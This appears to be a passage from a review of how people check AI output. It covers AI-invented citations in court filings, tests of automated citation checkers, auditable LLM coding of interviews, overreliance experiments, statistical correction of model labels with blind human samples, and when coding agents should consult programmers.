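Charlotin's database collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,203 by 19 October, with 1,264 of those cases dating from 2026.

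The number of cases involving lawyers has grown quickly. Vaquill AI counted the American entries that involved lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. Like the earlier count of American cases, these figures prove that checks have failed but don't give a failure rate. Even the growth is hard to interpret, because the number of recorded cases depends on several things:

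recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × chance that a court notices and records it

In the hypothetical figures below, recorded cases double even though lawyers become twice as good at keeping invented material out of their filings:

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share with invented material | 2% | 1% |
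| Chance that a court records it | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 400 |

Nobody knows the real values, but more lawyers probably use AI each year, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases. Some of the growth in the number of invented cases found would therefore have happened even if lawyers' checking had stayed the same.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classifies 64% of his entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers, but warns that these figures don't establish how often either group makes mistakes. In 114 American cases analysed by Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, 90% of the law firms were solo practices or small firms. This would show that such firms are more careless than larger ones only if they produced less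 than 90% of the AI-assisted filings.

Court records probably also understate the errors that take longest to find. *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, published in Legal Reader, reports a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescribed cases and 20% were false quotations. An opposing lawyer who can't find a case knows immediately that something is wrong, but may never notice a misleading description of a case she hasn't read. Even so, Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for.

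### What automated checkers find

Software could look up every citation in a brief before a lawyer files it. To test how well AI does this, Liu and colleagues took excerpts from court briefs written before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. They also added case summaries written by language models, and many of these summaries were wrong. The AI checkers could search the web and CourtListener.

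GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its warnings were correct. For every 100 errors, these rates imply roughly:

| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | 20 |

A lawyer who used GPT-5 would have to check about 206 warnings to find 84 errors. That may be worthwhile before an important hearing, but she might start to ignore the warnings if most of them were false. In a carefully written brief, where errors are rarer than in the test, an even larger share of the warnings would be false.

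Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from it. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of these, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%.

The checkers were generally good at finding invented cases and mismatched names. Wrong page references were the hardest to find. GPT-5 found 52.8% of them, partly because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers. It found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed cases. The researchers created some of the misdescriptions by altering a brief's correct description of a case to make it wrong. A real brief may exaggerate a decision more subtly, which would probably be harder to detect.

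Longer documents could also be harder for the software to check. GPT-5 could take up to 30 steps per excerpt, and running out of steps explained more than a third of the missed errors that the researchers examined. The typical excerpt contained two citations, whereas the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000. However, the software found over ten citation mistakes that the people who wrote the original briefs had missed.

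Demir tested whether models can recognise that none of the available authorities fits. He used 5,314 passages in which an American court cites a case and briefly states what that case decided. He removed each statement and asked models to choose the right one from a list. For 1,670 passages, he left the right statement off the list, so the correct answer was "none". Six ordinary language models chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those passages.

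A second model can catch some of these mistakes. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if another model, which gives probabilities instead of writing text, chose the same option. This cut wrong citations from 184 to 94 per 1,000 passages, but raised the number of passages sent to a person unnecessarily from 30 to 127. Avoiding 90 wrong citations seems worth 97 more unnecessary reviews when a wrong citation can lead to a fine and each review takes a few minutes.

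Ninety-four wrong citations per 1,000 is still far too many for lawyers to file without reading the cases, and Demir doesn't suggest that they should. His test also gave models a short passage and a list of options, whereas a lawyer may have to find one relevant paragraph in a 60-page decision. Neither his test nor the one by Liu and colleagues covered a brief that leaves out the leading case against the client, an omission that software checking one citation at a time would not detect.

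## The case for redesigning review

Supporters of redesign agree that reviewers miss many errors, but they think the cause is often the task organisations give them. A reviewer who judges a finished draft on the same evidence as the model adds little if the model is the better judge. She can add much more if she knows something the model doesn't, such as when a client wants to retire or that a gym's classes run back to back. BASS draws on such knowledge by having analysts label documents, and AutoAnalysis gives the idea some support because it links divided work to better results.

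Researchers have developed four main designs: records that link a result to its source, interfaces that discourage hasty acceptance, blind checks of a random sample, and agents that consult a person at important moments.

### From a passage to a theme

Jeldtoft and Yousef built an audit trail for thematic analysis, which they describe in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026). They used interviews about Danish family life between the 1950s and 1970s, which high-school students had collected. Their workflow runs on Mistral 7B, a small open model that researchers can keep on their own machines, so sensitive interviews don't go to an outside company. It has six steps:

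1. Software divides each interview into segments of two consecutive questions and their answers.
2. The model reads one segment at a time and gives it up to three codes, each with a written justification.
3. Software links every code and justification to the segment's identification number.
4. The model drafts some themes from 12 randomly chosen codes.
5. It takes the other codes one by one and either assigns each to a theme, with another justification, or sets it aside.
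6. Whenever it has set aside 20 codes, it looks at a random 12 and updates the themes.

A reviewer can start from a theme, see which codes it contains, read why the model put them there, and open the passages behind them. Ordinary software maintains the links, so the model can't invent a source the way Copilot invented quotations.

Jeldtoft and Yousef tested the workflow on five interviews, which contained 291 segments. One researcher analysed all the interviews by hand, and two others coded five of the segments. Two experts then rated the codes for those five segments without knowing who or what had produced them.

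| | Model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codes per segment (291 segments, one person) | 2.33 | 1.85 |
| How well the codes covered the passage, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.13 |
| Quality of the justifications, out of 5 | 3.80 | 2.73 |
| Number of themes (one person) | 10 | 19 |
| Average codes per theme | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Codes in the largest theme | 148 | 54 |

The model's codes covered the passages about as well as people's did. Its small lead is weak evidence that it codes better, because the comparison used only five segments and people scored higher on two of them.

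The model's themes were fewer and much broader. Jeldtoft and Yousef suspect that their procedure encourages this, because the model compares each new code with the existing themes and may be more likely to fit the code into one of them than to set it aside. A person can reconsider all the themes at once. The comparison relies on one small model and one person's analysis, so the evidence for the codes is limited. There is almost no evidence for the themes, because nobody independently assessed their quality.

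### Why a traceable result can still be wrong

In two of the published examples, the links work but the conclusions look doubtful. In one, a woman describes her job at a brewery and says that she had a good life. The model applied the code "positive life experience" and justified it partly by her "happy family". She mentions her husband and their apartment and wonders whether the questions about children come next, but she says nothing about a happy family.

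The other example is a theme called "Struggles in Education", which the model describes as covering repetition, challenges and bad experiences with teachers. Its codes include "economic hardship" and "limited access to child healthcare". Some of the passages behind those codes may mention school too, but the labels suggest that the model put them in the wrong theme. A reviewer could follow every link from theme to passage, find none broken, and still miss the problem unless she asked whether each step made sense.

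The justifications for codes may not help a reviewer much. The evaluators in the study by Martinez Montes and colleagues warned that a persuasive justification can hide a weak code. An audit trail also starts from the codes the model produced, so it can't lead a reviewer to an idea the model missed.

The model produced about 136 codes per test interview. If the project's 570 interviews are similar, it would produce about 77,000 codes, and a reviewer who spent half a minute per code following links would need more than 640 hours. Reviewers therefore need a way to decide which links to follow.

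### Answering before seeing the advice

Audit trails give reviewers something to check but don't make them check it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that interrupt quick acceptance of a model's recommendations. One common version makes people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, which should preserve whatever they know that the model doesn't.

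These features reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. But people tended to perform better with the designs they trusted and liked less, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might choose the wrong one. Most of the benefit went to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Forcing functions may therefore be least effective for reviewers with a low need for cognition, even though these reviewers need them most.

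Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, looked at what happens after people have committed to an answer. They gave 400 crowdworkers two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. The others saw one of three modified versions:

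- advice with a reminder to verify it;
- advice with red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability;
- an argument for the answer that left out the answer itself.

The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 56% |
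| With highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% |

Even after committing to an answer, people who saw ordinary advice followed it 56% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment can't show whether answering first helped, because everyone had to do it.

Highlighting made people reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to reject more right advice, but that difference could be due to chance. This trade-off matters more when the model is usually right. If the advice were right in 90% of disagreements and people behaved as they did in the table, they would choose correctly 64% of the time with ordinary advice and 53% of the time with highlighting.

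The reminder was the only version that significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (p = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, so one significant result could easily be luck. The improvement didn't recur in their other task, estimating how many beans were in a jar. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears with every answer.

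On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about the advice than after they made the right one. Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Leaving out the final answer added the most time. In the bean task, it nearly doubled how long people spent on the advice, relative to their first attempt.

For longer work, requiring reviewers to write their own answer first can take as much time as the model saves. A lawyer who had to write her own brief before opening the model's draft would save very little time. She could instead list the main cases she expected to see, which would take a few minutes and might help her notice if the draft left out the leading case against her client. No experiment seems to have tested this compromise.

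### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Another way to help reviewers is to give them evidence they can check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw prepared answers from an imaginary model that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

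| What came with the model's answer | People's accuracy when the model was right | People's accuracy when the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a reliance aid should. But people shown sources without explanations still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

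Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the model is right:

expected accuracy = *a* × accuracy when the model is right + (1 − *a*) × accuracy when it is wrong

Here *a* is the share of questions the model gets right. Based on the figures in the table, people would do better with sources alone if *a* is below about 57%, and better with sources and an explanation if it is above that. At 90%, they would score about 69% with sources alone and 74% with an explanation as well. Both scores are well below the model's 90%, although people would probably follow a model more often if they learned that it was usually right.

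Sources may have helped less than they could have because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, participants who clicked got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question. Clicking may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, since people who open sources may be more careful in other ways. The sources in the study were also all real and generally accurate, whereas a chatbot's links may not support what it says.

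Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't vary the contradictions deliberately, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap. They suggest that software could highlight contradictions for the reader.

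The effort of checking may explain why sources and explanations work in some settings and not in others. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to the relevant paragraph of a legal decision is more likely to meet this condition than a link to all 60 pages.

These experiments mostly use questions with one correct answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier research on overreliance for the same reason. A draft financial plan can contain sound and unsound advice in the same paragraph, and a client may accept some of it and change the rest. A design that helps people choose between yes and no may not help them decide which parts to accept and how to change the others.

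### Correcting a total with a blind sample

A researcher who wants to know something about a whole collection can adjust the overall result instead of correcting every label. To do this, she can have people label a random sample without seeing the model's labels, then use their labels to measure the model's errors.

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 social media posts as hate speech. An expert labels 500 randomly chosen posts, and a comparison with the model's labels reveals 45 false positives and 10 misses. False positives make the total too high and misses make it too low, so:

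corrected share = 30% − 45/500 + 10/500 = 30% − 9% + 2% = 23%

The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

margin = 1.96 × √((55/500 − 0.07²) / 500) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

In this formula, 55/500 is the share of labels that were wrong and 0.07 is the size of the correction. The researcher can report that about 20% to 26% of the posts are hate speech.

Using the model's labels directly would give an estimate of 30%, which is 7 points too high. The estimate would look very precise, with a margin of error of only about 0.9 points, because there are 10,000 posts. Many researchers would consider the labels good enough to use this way because they agreed with the expert's on 89% of the sample.

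The model still saves work. With the expert's labels for 500 posts alone, the margin would have been about 3.7 points. Reducing it to 2.8 would have taken labels for roughly 840 posts instead of 500.

### How the correction works in a larger analysis

Researchers often want to compare groups, not just count posts. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method called design-based supervised learning for such analyses. It gives each post a corrected value. For posts outside the sample, this is simply a prediction based on the model's label. For posts in the sample, it is:

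corrected value = prediction + (expert's label − prediction) / chance of selection

The full method trains a statistical model on the expert's labels to make the predictions. For simplicity, this example uses the language model's own labels as predictions, with 1 for hate speech and 0 for anything else. Each post had a 5% chance of selection, so each error in the sample stands for 20 errors in the collection. A false positive gets a value of 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19, and a miss gets 0 + (1 − 0)/0.05 = 20.

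These values make no sense for individual posts, but they add up correctly. The model marked 3,000 posts. Subtracting 20 for each of the 45 false positives and adding 20 for each of the 10 misses gives 2,300, or 23% of the collection. The researcher can then use the corrected values in a regression, a standard method for measuring how an outcome varies with characteristics such as age or gender.

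The correction matters even more if the model makes more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose half the posts are by women and half by men, the model marks 30% of each, and the expert labels 250 from each group:

| | Model's share | False positives | Misses | Corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts by women | 30% | 35 of 250 | 5 of 250 | 18% |
| Posts by men | 30% | 10 of 250 | 5 of 250 | 28% |

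The uncorrected labels show no difference between the groups, while the corrected ones show a gap of 10 points, with a margin of error of just under 6 points. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals computed from labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Their method raised that rate to close to 95%, and it also performed well on 18 real datasets.

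The method works even if the model's labels are badly biased, although better labels give a smaller margin of error. The researcher must know each text's chance of being selected for human review, and every text must have some chance. She can sample difficult texts more often if she accounts for this in the formula, but she can't just check whichever ones look suspicious.

The expert also has to work without seeing the model's labels, because they could sway the expert's judgment and hide the model's errors. If seeing them led the expert to accept 30 of the 45 false positives, the corrected share would be 29% instead of 23%. The margin of error would also shrink to about 2 points, making the less accurate result look more certain.

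### When the human labels are wrong too

People make mistakes even when they work blind, and the method treats their labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds another check. Two people label the random sample, and an expert then decides the correct label for some of those texts. The expert can review a larger share of the texts they disagree on, but must also review some they agree on, since both could have made the same mistake.

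The calculation uses the expert's decisions to correct the two people's labels, then uses those to correct the model's labels. In simulations and a partly simulated test on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's decisions. The gain depends on the two people's labels being informative.

Someone still has to make the final decision. Chew and Williams define the correct label as the one the expert's procedure would produce, so their method can't be used to judge whether that procedure is good. It therefore suits codebook research much better than reflexive analysis.

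The method also corrects totals, not individual results. If a law firm knows that 2% of its citations are wrong, it can better decide whether its checks are adequate, but a lawyer still won't know which citation to remove from her brief. The method can miss very rare errors too, because a random sample of 500 texts has only about a 39% chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 texts.

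### When to call on the programmer

A person can contribute to a coding agent's work before it is finished, but it is hard to decide when to interrupt her. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most agents work from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result. In its study of 48 people, 81% preferred checkpoints along the way. The researchers compared several other ways of timing the checkpoints, but only in simulations.

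Programmers also seem to want something between constant interruption and none. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, most of them very experienced. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, which 13 mentioned, was subtle bugs that get through review.

Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask. A programmer can set firm rules, such as never changing files in a certain folder, and software enforces them. For other actions, a statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, how confident the language model is, and how often the programmer has approved similar changes. In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig handled scores in three ways:

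| Score | What Hedwig does |
| --- | --- |
| Above 0.90 | Approves the action silently |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | Approves it but lists it for later inspection |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks the programmer |

Shukla and colleagues tested it with two imaginary programmers, one cautious and one permissive. They compared it with Claude Code given written instructions describing each programmer's preferences. The agents did two small tasks involving 11 changes, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided which changes each programmer would want to approve.

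| Programmer | Changes that needed approval | Hedwig | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times and caught all 4 | Asked twice and caught 2 |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

Hedwig missed less but interrupted more. The test had one run per condition and no real programmers, so it shows only that the mechanism can work, not whether people find more errors when Hedwig consults them.

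Learning from approvals could also backfire. A busy programmer who approves changes without reading them may teach the agent to ask her less often. Hedwig also records how carefully people review changes, which might limit this problem, but nobody has tested whether it does.

A more basic limitation is that some serious errors don't look risky. The error that merged back-to-back classes was a single character, and a model that had misinterpreted the requirement might still have high confidence in its code. An agent that judged risk by features like Hedwig's could easily approve that code silently.

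Asking the programmer about the requirement would probably work better than asking them to approve the code. In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) want agents to stop at "control points", where the programmer has a meaningful choice to make. Before writing any code, an agent could ask whether back-to-back classes should stay separate. The gym's programmer could answer in seconds, from knowledge the agent lacks. But the agent has to recognise when to ask, and Wang and colleagues say that researchers still have no principled way to identify such points.

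A company that lets an agent approve changes silently could use random checks to find out what the agent misses. If programmers examined 300 randomly chosen silent approvals and found no defects, the company could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of silent approvals were defective, provided the programmers caught every defect. If they caught only 39%, as participants did with silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the same result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 2.6%.
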